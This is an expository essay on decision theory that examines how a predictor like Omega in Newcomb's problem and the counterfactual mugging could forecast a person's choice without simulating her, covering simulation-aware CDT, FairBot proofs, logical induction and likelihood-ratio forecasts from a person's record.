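# Predicting a person's counterfactual choice without simulating them

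## Newcomb's problem, the counterfactual mugging and the predictor's method

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Many of its hardest problems involve a predictor, an agent that forecasts what a person will choose and acts on the forecast before the person has chosen. Writers usually call this predictor Omega and stipulate that it is honest and very good at forecasting, but they tend to say much less about how it forecasts. Omega is commonly pictured as running a simulation, a process that goes through the person's own reasoning step by step, and looking at the result. People regularly forecast one another's behavior without doing this, as when an employer judges an applicant from references or someone knows from long friendship which friend will pick up the bill.

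Omega's method is hardest to specify when it has to predict a counterfactual choice, which is what a person would do in a situation that has not arisen and may never arise. In Newcomb's problem, from the 1960s, Omega predicts a choice that the person later makes, whereas in the counterfactual mugging, from 2009, the person may never make the predicted choice.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem named after him, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed it in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). By the time she chooses, a predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would one-box, or left the box empty if it forecast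 that she would two-box.

| | Omega forecast one-boxing | Omega forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick described his predictor's track record but said little about its method. The person in his story has enormous confidence in the being because it has often correctly predicted her choices and other people's. Nozick put no figure on that confidence, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out, but later writers supplied one so that they could calculate. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use 99 percent. Gardner (1974), in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed a letter in which Nozick suggests imagining the being as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to check a theory of human psychology, or as God.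 Nozick doesn't say in the letter whether the student copies the brain's workings in full or relies on a few telling signs. To close one loophole, he did specify that the being puts no money in the opaque box if it expects someone to leave the choice to chance.

There is a good argument for each choice. At 99 percent accuracy, people who one-box average $990,000 and people who two-box average $11,000, so two-boxing looks foolish. But the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either column of the table taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Of the first 148 letters that readers sent to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. A few correspondents thought the right choice depends on what information the predictor had. They would try to settle on one box if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, but would take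 both if it had finished before then, since their thinking could no longer affect the forecast.

### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents the other problem. It was published on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this literature first appeared. Omega tells a person that it has just tossed a fair coin and, because the coin came up tails, asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would have paid the $100 on tails. She knows that Omega never lies, and she must decide whether to pay.

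Nesov does the sum from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know how the coin will land:

−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950

A person who would refuse gets $0 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100.

Nesov set up the problem to exclude the easy reasons for paying. The person learns of the game only after the toss, so she cannot have signed a contract that binds her to pay. The deal is unique and she will never meet Omega again, so she cannot be paying for the sake of her reputation. She also cannot be paying to benefit another version of herself. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world splits into branches with different outcomes, and a payer might think she was buying $10,000 for her counterpart in a heads branch. Nesov therefore stipulates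 that the coin lands tails in practically all the branches and that she does not care about the rest. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people generally agree that anyone who can commit herself in advance should do so, but they disagree about whether someone who never had the chance should pay.

In Newcomb's problem, the person's later choice shows whether Omega's forecast was right. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega needs a forecast only on heads, when it doesn't ask her for anything. Whether it pays the $10,000 therefore depends on a judgement about how she would have responded if the coin had landed tails and Omega had asked, and nothing that happens afterwards on heads can confirm or refute that judgement. Any record of success with such forecasts must come from tails, where Omega can make a forecast first and then ask. Nesov doesn't explain how Omega makes the forecast,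 writing only that it "can compute the counterfactual truth".

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents who are part of the world they reason about, describes a card game that needs no superhuman player and treats it as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to her opponent, who knows her habits thoroughly but cannot watch her once she has drawn. He then states how likely it is that her card is high, and the higher the probability he states, the more money she loses. If she draws a low card, she would save money by showing it. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, and she loses heavily whenever she draws one. Keeping a low card hidden therefore loses her some money now, but it is part of a policy that would have reduced her loss if she had drawn a high card. Her opponent can reward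 or punish her for this policy just by knowing her well.

### Four ways of choosing

Three theories dominate the debate, along with a principle that one can graft onto any of them. The table gives the usual verdicts.

| Way of choosing | Rule | Newcomb's problem | The mugging, once asked on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory (CDT) | Choose the act with the best expected effects | Take both boxes | Refuse |
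| Evidential decision theory (EDT) | Choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome | Take one box | Refuse |
| Functional decision theory (FDT) | Choose the output of your decision procedure that would be best wherever that output matters | Take one box | Pay |
| Updateless choice | Follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in | Take one box | Pay |

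A causal decision theorist reasons that she cannot now change whether Omega put money in the box, and that handing over $100 on tails brings about nothing good. A story in Nozick's letter shows the appeal of this view. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarly work. The son would like to be an academic, but he considers becoming a baseball player instead because scholars in his position are more likely to have the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it surely is, because the son's career has no bearing on who his father was. A causal decision theorist thinks one-boxers make the same mistake.

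An evidential decision theorist chooses the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she had taken only the opaque box would be very good news, because the box would almost certainly be full. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega has already told her that the coin came up tails, so learning that she had paid would mean only that she was $100 poorer.

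Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed FDT. They treat a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function, which more than one physical system can compute. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call two events subjunctively dependent when both depend on the output of the same procedure. A follower of FDT facing the two boxes asks what else would be different if her procedure gave the answer "one box". If Omega based its forecast on an accurate model of that procedure, the forecast would be different too, so she counts the million in favour of one-boxing. A gene doesn't compute her procedure, so she would ignore it, as a causal decision theorist does. In the mugging, she pays on tails because her procedure's answer to Omega's request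 is also what Omega tries to work out on heads.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, divide FDT into two components. FDT counts logical as well as physical links between decisions, and it evaluates a decision rule without first taking account of what the agent has observed. The second component, updateless choice, can be used without the first. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best according to her earlier beliefs, then does what it prescribes for the situation she is in. In the mugging, before the coin was tossed, the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 and the policy of refusing had an expected value of nothing, so she pays even though she can see that the coin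 landed tails. As *Embedded Agency* notes, this makes sense only if the earlier self could have foreseen all the situations that might come up.

Some of these verdicts depend on how Omega works. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* examines when CDT and EDT would have an agent agree to the mugging in advance, assuming that Omega scans the person and runs a simulation. A causal decision theorist would promise to pay if asked before the scan, because her promise would then affect what the simulation does. She would decline if asked after the scan, even if the coin had not yet landed. An evidential decision theorist would agree at any time before she learns how the coin fell, provided she believes her choice is strongly correlated with what the simulation does. The entry acknowledges in a footnote that she need not believe this, and that the correlation is just "a typical part of the problem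 set-up". It also assumes that she gives no weight to the possibility that she is the simulated copy. Without the simulation, it is unclear whether the correlation remains.

### How Omega might know

Omega could arrive at its forecast in several quite different ways, which ask for less and less knowledge of how the person thinks:

- It could simulate the person in full, perhaps in enough detail that the simulation has experiences of its own.
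- It could reason about her decision procedure without running it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the predictor's model may be a mental one or a set of notes on scratch paper. If Omega knows that someone is a convinced causal decision theorist, it needs very little paper to forecast that she will two-box.
- It could read her record: whatever was fixed before the choice and is available to Omega, such as how she acted in the past or what she has written about problems like this one (some people have, after all, announced online whether they would pay). The brain measurements of Nozick's graduate student might belong here too, depending on what the student does with them.
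- It could go by a trait that she shares with many others. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor knows nothing about a person except which she is.

MacAskill, a philosopher, adds that the predictor need only do better than chance for a Newcomb problem to arise. Some of Gardner's readers had calculated that, with Newcomb's payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average payoff once the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, provided that it is equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take both. Crude methods could well be accurate enough, so the question is whether the method affects what one should do.

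Wei Dai's formulation of the mugging helps to locate that difference. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced updateless choice, Dai writes the problem as a short computer program. One line runs the agent's decision procedure to find out whether she pays. Another calls a function that stands for Omega's forecast, and Dai leaves the contents of that function blank. He concludes that paying is the best choice if choosing to pay makes the function sufficiently more likely to return "pay". At Nesov's stakes, the increase must exceed one percentage point. A function that worked through the agent's own procedure would easily meet this condition, but one that looked up her nationality would not, because it would return the same answer whatever she now decided.

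In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) reach a related conclusion about Newcomb's problem. They find that the arguments for taking one box and for taking both assume different relationships between the choice and the prediction.

A predictor can be accurate even if its forecast about a person doesn't depend on what she would choose, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that nearly all Scots would pay Omega, nearly all the English would refuse, and Omega predicts from nationality alone. Its forecasts will be right almost every time. But Omega would forecast that a Scot will pay even if she were going to refuse. Its success rate describes the population, and that alone can't tell her whether the forecast about her would have been different if she were going to choose differently.

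A causal decision theorist takes both boxes and keeps her $100 whatever method Omega used, but the method matters a great deal for the other theories. MacAskill argues that if the predictor relies on nationality or past conduct, a follower of FDT must treat the prediction as a mere statistical regularity and take both boxes. He counts this against FDT because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares do think it matters that the predictor, unlike a gene, has built an accurate model of the agent and reasoned about what she will do. A predictor that has only read her old comments falls somewhere between a gene and a predictor with such a model.

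## Simulated copies, and finding an answer without one

Suppose Omega predicts a person's choice by running a conscious copy of her, a simulation detailed enough to have its own experiences. The copy also sees two boxes and wonders how many to take. She has the original's memories and follows the same train of thought, so neither of them can tell from her experience which one she is. Causal decision theory's usual recommendations depend on the person choosing being sure she is the original. If she isn't sure, even a causal decision theorist can have reason to take one box, or to hand over the $100.

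### Choosing when you may be the copy

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student, lays out the order of events in Newcomb's problem. Omega picks a person, scans her and runs a copy of her in a staged version of the problem. It then fills the real opaque box or leaves it empty, depending on what the copy chose. Finally, it shows the boxes to the original, who makes her own choice. Every influence runs forwards in time, because the copy's choice causes the forecast and the original's choice affects only what she takes home.

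The post assumes that the person choosing thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and that either way she wants the original to get as much money as possible. If she is the copy, she controls what goes into the opaque box but not what the original later does, so the post treats the original's choice as a coin flip. If she is the original, it treats the contents of the box as a coin flip. The original's average winnings are then as follows.

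| | If she is the copy | If she is the original | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
| She takes both boxes | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

The coin flips make no difference to the comparison. If she is the copy, taking one box makes the original $1,000,000 richer whatever the original does. If she is the original, taking both makes her $1,000 richer whatever the box contains. Writing p for the probability that she is the copy, one-boxing has the better expected effects when

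p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

which is true once p exceeds about 0.1 percent. A causal decision theorist who sees one chance in 500 that she is the copy should therefore take one box.

The counterfactual mugging works in the same way. Omega needs a forecast only on heads, so suppose that it runs a copy only then, tells her that the coin landed tails and asks her for $100. Someone who hears this request is either the copy on heads or the original on tails. If she is the copy, paying wins the original $10,000, and if she is the original, it costs her $100:

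$10,000 × 0.5 − $100 × 0.5 = $4,950

Nesov got the same figure for someone who did not yet know how the coin had landed. Here a causal decision theorist reaches it even after Omega has asked her to pay, without adopting updateless decision-making. At these stakes, she should pay if she thinks the probability that she is the copy is above about 1 percent.

No choice in the story affects anything earlier, although one reader of the post complained that a theory which lets a choice affect an earlier forecast no longer deserves the name CDT. The person is only uncertain about her place in the sequence, and someone pointed out in reply that such uncertainty is ordinary. A woman may know from family stories that she descends from a famous person without knowing whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild, and CDT can still advise her.

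The argument makes it harder to maintain that Omega is honest. Omega tells the copy that it has already made its forecast, which isn't true yet, and in the mugging it tells her that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. Omega could stay honest by announcing that its listener is either a simulation or the real person. But someone who heard that might stop thinking about the money and start worrying that Omega will switch her off as soon as she answers.

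### What the copy wants, and how many copies there are

That worry bears on the weakest assumption in the calculation, that the copy cares about the original's money. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here, and replies only that anyone designing an agent would want to build this concern in. A copy who cares only about her own fortunes has no reason to secure the million, since she will never spend it. If she values whatever she finds in the simulated boxes, she gets more by taking both. The original also gets more by taking both, so CDT recommends two-boxing, as it usually does.

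A defender can answer that self-interest should extend to anyone who shares one's identity, and that the copy diverged from the original only moments ago. But people disagree about what makes someone the same person. A woman might refuse to be thrown into the sun even if Omega promised to replace her with an atom-for-atom duplicate. She evidently thinks that being the same person takes more than resemblance, so if she turned out to be the copy, she would have little reason to regard the original's bank balance as her own.

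Intuitions vary widely in the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*. One reader says he would mainly want to stop Omega from creating and murdering copies of him. Another compares himself to a program that Omega has copied onto 10,000 USB sticks. He wouldn't mind if Omega destroyed all but one of the copies and gave the remaining one a faster computer, and he would choose whatever benefits the real him, whether or not he is the real one. The calculation fits the second reader's preferences, but it gives the first no reason to pay unless he also wants the original to profit from what he regards as a murder.

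Even someone who shares the second reader's attitude runs into trouble if there is more than one copy. Suppose Omega worsens the terms of the mugging: it asks for $101 on tails, and on heads gives only $100 to those who would have paid. Being a payer now loses 50 cents a game on average. With a single copy, the calculation gives the same answer and she refuses. But suppose Omega runs two copies on heads. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either copy or the original, she has a two-thirds chance of being a copy, and paying looks like a good deal:

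$100 × 2/3 − $101 × 1/3 = $33

Someone who reasons this way will pay every time, and over many games Omega will take more and more of her money.

The sum counts the prize twice, since the two copies' payments together win only one prize. If each copy takes credit for half of it, the expected gain of $33 becomes a loss of 33 cents, and she refuses. But a causal decision theorist may not be entitled to divide the credit this way. If Omega awards the prize only when both copies pay, and the other copy is going to pay, then her own payment decides whether the original gets the full $100, so under CDT she should count all of it. An updateless agent avoids the difficulty by evaluating the policy of paying as a whole, which loses 50 cents on average however many copies Omega runs.

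It also matters that Omega bases her forecast on the copy. Suppose she forecasts in some other way, and on heads a penniless friend of hers runs a copy and feeds it Omega's speech. A person who hears the request may now be the friend's copy. But Omega never looks at that copy, so its payment wins nothing for anyone, and CDT gives the person no reason to pay.

The argument doesn't apply when nobody runs a copy. A person who knows that Omega works without copies knows that she is the original, so under CDT she should again take both boxes and keep her $100.

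The argument still fails if the simulation is unconscious. She can tell that she isn't the simulation, because she has experiences, so she takes both boxes. The simulation would go through the same reasoning, including the claim to have experiences, and also choose both boxes, so the opaque box would be empty. According to CDT, she would have nothing to regret, since her choice didn't cause the forecast.

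The thresholds are so low that a causal decision theorist may have reason to take one box even if she only suspects that Omega runs conscious copies. How seriously she should take that suspicion depends on whether a predictor could be as accurate as Omega without running such copies.

### Does accurate prediction require a copy?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that a predictor could not predict a person's choice without simulating her. He wanted to take one box in Newcomb's problem without believing that the future affects the past. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. On this definition, whatever predicts a person as well as she could predict herself is another instance of her, much as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

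He then describes someone whose mind wanders as she stands in front of the boxes. The Predictor's smugness reminds her of a summer camp counsellor who once lectured her about hiding candy bars. She counts the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict her choice, the Predictor would have had to know which memory would surface and what she would do with it. Since she could let the choice depend on any memory or mood, Aaronson concludes that anyone who can reliably predict it can predict everything else about her too. He calls the task "you-complete", adapting a computer science term for problems at least as hard as every other problem in their class. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues similarly that a person could defeat a predictor by basing choices on any mental process it can't follow.

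A commenter called Wolfgang objected that the Predictor needs to forecast only which box she will pick, which might involve only a small part of her brain. Aaronson answered with the candy bar example, arguing that she could base her choice on any part of her mind, so the Predictor can't safely leave any part out. When another commenter replied that people have limited computing power and can't base a choice on just anything, Aaronson narrowed his claim. He said the Predictor must be able to predict her choice and anything else it might depend on. He thinks this is still enough to create a second instance of her, at least at the moment of choosing.

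The argument depends heavily on what the choice *might* be sensitive to. She could decide by counting letters, so a method that ignores her memories can't be right about her in every conceivable case. But Omega may not need her memories if she will in fact decide in a simpler way. Most people who take one box do so because they want the million, and many could have told Omega this years earlier.

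Anyone who wants the million also has good reason not to be a letter-counter. Nozick's being leaves the box empty if it expects her to leave the choice to chance. Aaronson considers a different arrangement, in which the Predictor knows only her probability of taking one box, q, and fills the box with that same probability. Her average winnings are then

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q)

which is largest when q = 1. Under either arrangement, people who want to be rich do best by being easy to predict.

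How accurate Omega has to be also matters. Aaronson's Predictor has played hundreds of games and never been wrong, but a predictor that errs 1 percent of the time would still have about one chance in twenty of getting through 300 games without a mistake. Such a record is good evidence of a low error rate, but much weaker evidence that the predictor could cope with someone determined to confuse it.

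Soares gives another reason for doubt in *Notes on Can You Control the Past*. He distinguishes himself, a whole person, from the procedure inside him that makes his decisions. He compares two people with calculators. One wants to know whether 7 divides 1331 so that she can place a bet. The other later checks whether 1331 is prime, and tries dividing it by 7 along the way. The first person got her answer without doing the longer calculation. Omega might likewise need to reproduce only the part of someone that decides about boxes. That part could be much smaller than the whole person and might lack memories of things like summer camp.

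Omega might not need to run even that much. In the thread under *Counterfactual Mugging*, someone replies to the reader who complained about murdered copies that Omega could calculate "just your decision" without constructing anything that matters morally. The reply suggests that it might be enough to check whether the person holds a particular decision theory. Wolfgang had similarly suggested to Aaronson that if Aaronson's solution to Newcomb's problem became famous, the Predictor would need to find out only whether someone knew and accepted it.

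### Deducing a choice from a rule

The suggestion is easy to carry out in a simple case. Suppose Omega knows that someone follows CDT, that she understands the mugging as Nesov describes it, and that she is sure she isn't a copy. She will think that paying can only leave her $100 poorer, so she will refuse. This deduction resembles her own reasoning in outline, but it leaves out the hesitation, the stray memories and everything else that would make a simulation of her a plausible subject of experience. The same deduction would work for anyone who shared her decision theory and her beliefs about the problem.

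Any of the premises could be false. People sometimes profess theories they don't act on, and they sometimes misread problems. The premise about copies is especially easy to get wrong. A woman persuaded by simulation-aware CDT would pay because she thinks she may be a copy, even though this Omega only makes deductions and never runs copies. To predict her choice, Omega must know what she believes about it. If it does, she receives $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads, because her mistaken belief would have led her to pay.

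Sceptics reply that working out what a process would do is just another way of running it. A man might say that his software doesn't run programs, but only works out what they would output if somebody ran them. If it does this by working out each successive state of the program, it is an interpreter, which is software for running programs. A predictor that deduced each of a person's thoughts in turn would likewise be simulating her, whatever the procedure was called.

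But some ways of working out an answer skip the steps that produce it. Suppose a program shuffles numbers for a million steps, throws the result away and prints 42. A programmer who reads the code can see that it will print 42 without following a single shuffle. Even if her reasoning counts as running a compressed version of the program, that version is one line long and contains none of the shuffling. Similarly, someone who barely knows the rules of chess can confidently predict that he will lose to a grandmaster, although he couldn't predict any of the grandmaster's moves. Whether a person's choice can be predicted without following the rest of her thinking depends on the person. A convinced causal decision theorist is fairly close to the program that prints 42, unlike Aaronson's letter-counter.

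### Proofs about programs

If the agent is itself a program, a predictor can replace this informal reasoning with proof. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One program, FairBot, searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

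FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because a proof that the program cooperates follows immediately from its code. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent.

Its match against another FairBot is harder. If each tried to find out what the other would do by running it, the first would have to run the second running the first, and neither would ever finish. Proof avoids the regress by way of Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic. Suppose a system of this kind can prove, of some statement P, that *if P is provable, then P is true*. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. The argument goes like this:

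1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P has a proof, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove it. The system therefore proves that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
5. FairBot's search turns up the proof, and FairBot cooperates.

Each program correctly predicts the other without running it. Their code can differ, as long as both follow FairBot's rule. The simplest version puts no limit on the search, but a search that stops after a fixed number of steps also succeeds if the limit is high enough.

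A more cautious program from the same paper, PrudentBot, comes closer to Omega's task in the mugging. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent would cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second requirement stops it from cooperating needlessly with opponents who cooperate with everyone. The match against the always-defecting program may never take place, so PrudentBot is acting on a counterfactual choice, which it predicts by reasoning from its opponent's code.

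People don't have readable code, and the method can fail even for programs that do. If the opponent is complicated, there may be no proof short enough for FairBot to find, so it defects against a program that might have cooperated. A failed proof search doesn't even provide an estimate of what the opponent will do, although a predictor deciding whether to fill a box would usually settle for a good estimate instead of the certainty of a proof.

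### Probabilities before the computation finishes

Ordinary probability theory is little help in estimating the output of a computation, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. The output of a fully specified program follows from its code, so such a reasoner would give each possible output a probability of zero or one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for reasoners who haven't had time to work everything out. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones like "this program will output *pay*", and revises them as it computes further.

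The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 percent. The traders are strategies for buying and selling shares that a computer can carry out quickly. The algorithm sets its prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast strategy could detect, that strategy could make unlimited profits by betting on it, so the prices have to reflect the pattern.

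Suppose someone can quickly write down a long series of programs, each of which takes far longer to run than the last and can be proved to output *pay*. For later programs in the series, the algorithm comes to give that output a probability close to one, in much less time than it would take to run them or find the proofs. When it can find no pattern, it uses frequencies. For a digit of π too far out to calculate, it gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one in ten.

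These guarantees concern the long run and don't specify when the probabilities become good. The algorithm is also much too slow to use. Still, it shows that a reasoner can have sensible and improving expectations about a computation's output without running it first. Such an estimate is enough for Omega if, as MacAskill argues, a predictor only has to beat chance to create a Newcomb problem.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

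A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* argues that Omega can't discover what an agent will do by inspecting its source code, because this would violate Rice's theorem. Under this theorem from the theory of computation, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

This applies to paying Omega. For any computation, we can write a program that first runs the computation and then outputs "pay", so the program pays only if the computation ends. A procedure that could always determine whether a program would pay could therefore always determine whether a computation would end, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

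Another commenter replied that the theorem concerns a procedure that works for all programs, and that many particular programs are predictable. The objector countered that Omega's powers then extend only to a limited class of agents. That is true, but Newcomb's problem requires only that the agent facing the boxes be predictable. The theorem also doesn't prevent a predictor from answering correctly in many cases and admitting ignorance in the rest, or from giving probabilities.

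Rice's theorem also gives simulation no advantage. Running a program that never stops doesn't reveal that it will never stop, so a simulator faces the same limit as any other predictor. The theorem's hard cases also depend on programs that may run forever, whereas a person with an hour to choose will have chosen, or failed to choose, by the end of it.

For processes with a time limit, the more relevant result is the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that no general method can find the outcome of every such process in much less time than the process takes. Some agents will therefore be too intricate for any shortcut, and Omega will have to run them or guess. An agent that can work out the predictor's answer and then do the opposite poses a special difficulty, covered in the later discussion of bluffing. None of these results shows that a typical person, asked for $100, is too intricate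 for a shortcut.

### When a model of someone is a person

Omega may therefore have many methods that stop short of a full simulation, but how far short must it stop to avoid creating a person? Yudkowsky raises this question in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) about an artificial intelligence that tries to understand the people around it. He compares this to astronomy, where early models used cycles and epicycles that didn't resemble the solar system, but the most accurate predictions came from simulating simplified planets moment by moment. The most accurate model of a human being may likewise be a detailed simulation. If the machine used such a model of Yudkowsky to predict how he would answer when asked whether he was conscious, the model would say that it seemed to have experiences, for much the same reasons he would. A machine that tested millions of hypotheses about someone might create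 millions of people and delete each one when its hypothesis failed.

He proposes that the machine should check its models with a *nonperson predicate*, a test that returns 1 for anything that is a person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything that isn't. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that the model is not a person, while a result of 1 is inconclusive. Allowing the test to return 1 for things that aren't people makes it easier to devise, because one needs to understand consciousness only well enough to recognise some things that definitely lack it. One could combine several such tests and use any model that received a 0 from at least one of them.

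Yudkowsky admits that he has no such test apart from trivial ones. A test that returned 1 for everything, for example, would meet the definition but wouldn't approve any model. He also rejects the argument that a model containing abstractions and uncertainties can't be conscious. Labelling part of a model "abstract" doesn't remove it from the computation, and the parts may still interact in whatever way produces experience. A good model of a person might therefore not get a 0, even if its maker had greatly simplified it.

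Some of his readers suggested that the machine could reason about a forbidden model without running it, as a mathematician might prove something about a program. One of them added that this reasoning is also a computation and would have to pass the test too. This is the same problem as that of the man with the unusual interpreter, because reasoning that reproduced a person's thoughts one by one would be no safer than a simulation.

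Another reader proposed a test that would approve only computations that provably don't consist of repeatedly applying the same operation to its own output. He thought it would permit one or two matrix multiplications. But it would not approve FairBot, because FairBot searches for a proof in a long repetitive loop, even though hardly anyone would think FairBot is a person.

The deduction about the causal decision theorist should pass any reasonable test for showing that a model is not a person, since it consists of a few lines that apply equally to thousands of people. A full simulation of her should fail. Other models fall between these two and include her temperament, her habits of argument and her likely second thoughts, and nobody has a test for how detailed such a model must be to count as a person. Yudkowsky's concern is greatest for a machine designed to predict everything people say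 and do as precisely as possible. Omega needs the answer to only one yes-or-no question, and for many people it could get a good answer from a model much too crude to raise the concern.

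## Inferring a counterfactual choice from comments and records

Omega may be able to predict whether someone would pay just by reading what she has already written. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* thought that anyone could "do pretty well" by guessing from people's comments. Another said he could predict from a colleague's attendance record that she would come to work the next day. A *record-reading predictor* bases its forecast about a person only on her record. Neither reader explained how to turn a record into a forecast, but probability theory has a standard method.

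### From a base rate to a forecast

Omega starts with the base rate, the share of the population who would pay. For each piece of evidence, it calculates a *likelihood ratio* by dividing the share of payers who have that evidence by the share of refusers who have it. It writes the base rate as odds, multiplies the odds by the ratios, and converts the result back into a probability.

The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose half the population would pay, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Of those who would pay, 80 percent have written "I would pay" somewhere online. So have 20 percent of those who would refuse, perhaps because they believed it at the time. The comment therefore has a ratio of 4. Omega also looks for a history of repaying debts that nobody could have enforced, and finds one for 60 percent of payers and 30 percent of refusers, a ratio of 2. For a woman with both,

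1 × 4 × 2 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 mean a probability of about 89 percent, so Omega predicts that she would pay. It makes this prediction without simulating what she would think when asked.

A story in the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging* suggests why a record of repaying debts is relevant but weak evidence. A lottery van calls while you are out, with only two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, it loses, and he asks you for his $100 back. One reader thought you would owe Bob the money. Another pointed out that paying Bob is also an investment in a long friendship, which nobody has with Omega. Some people who always repay their friends would therefore refuse Omega, so the example gives a debt history to 30 percent of refusers.

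Missing evidence also changes the odds. 20 percent of payers never wrote the comment, compared with 80 percent of refusers, so its absence has a ratio of 1/4. The absence of a debt history has a ratio of 40/70, or 4/7. Someone with neither the comment nor a debt history has odds of 1 to 7 of being a payer, or a 12.5 percent chance.

The forecast also depends heavily on the base rate. If only one person in ten would pay, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the comment and debt history raise them to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 percent. Omega would then forecast that the same woman would refuse.

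### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios assumes that within each group, payers and refusers, people who wrote the comment are no more likely than the others to have the debt history. This assumption is often false. If a woman has posted "I would pay" twice, counting both posts gives odds of 16 to 1. But if everyone who posts it once posts it twice, the odds are still 4 to 1 because the second post adds no information.

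The overlap can be harder to spot. Suppose that people who like to be known for keeping their word tend both to write the comment and to repay their debts. Suppose also that, among payers and refusers alike, 70 percent of those who wrote the comment have the debt history, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't. Then 60 percent of all payers and 30 percent of all refusers have the debt history, as before. The table shows how 1,000 people would divide in each case.

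| What Omega finds | Independent evidence: payers / refusers | Chance of paying | Overlapping evidence: payers / refusers | Chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and debt history | 240 / 30 | 89% | 280 / 70 | 80% |
| Comment only | 160 / 70 | 70% | 120 / 30 | 80% |
| Debt history only | 60 / 120 | 33% | 20 / 80 | 20% |
| Neither | 40 / 280 | 12.5% | 80 / 320 | 20% |

When the evidence overlaps, the debt history adds nothing once Omega has read the comment, and the figure of 89 percent should have been 80 percent. Omega can't detect the overlap from the separate rates for comments and debts, because those rates are the same with or without it. Omega has to count how many payers and how many refusers have both. The error grows quickly as overlapping evidence accumulates. Ten posts that express the same self-image, each with a ratio of 4, would appear to give odds of more than a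 million to one.

Overlap harms Omega's confidence more than its forecasts. If Omega forecasts whichever choice is more likely, then in both cases it forecasts that everyone who wrote the comment would pay and everyone who didn't would refuse. It would make the same forecasts without the debt history.

### When payers do better than refusers

Two numbers describe how well such a predictor performs. The *hit rate*, t, is the share of payers who Omega says would pay. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of refusers who Omega says would pay. For the predictor that reads only the comment, t is 80 percent and f is 20 percent. The difference t − f is the predictor's *discrimination*, here 60 percentage points. In Newcomb's problem, t and f describe forecasts of one-boxing. They fit easily into Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. As *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey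 added to the usual table of payoffs a second table with the probability of each state given each act. In that second table, the hit rate is the probability that the predictor forecast one box, given that the person takes one.

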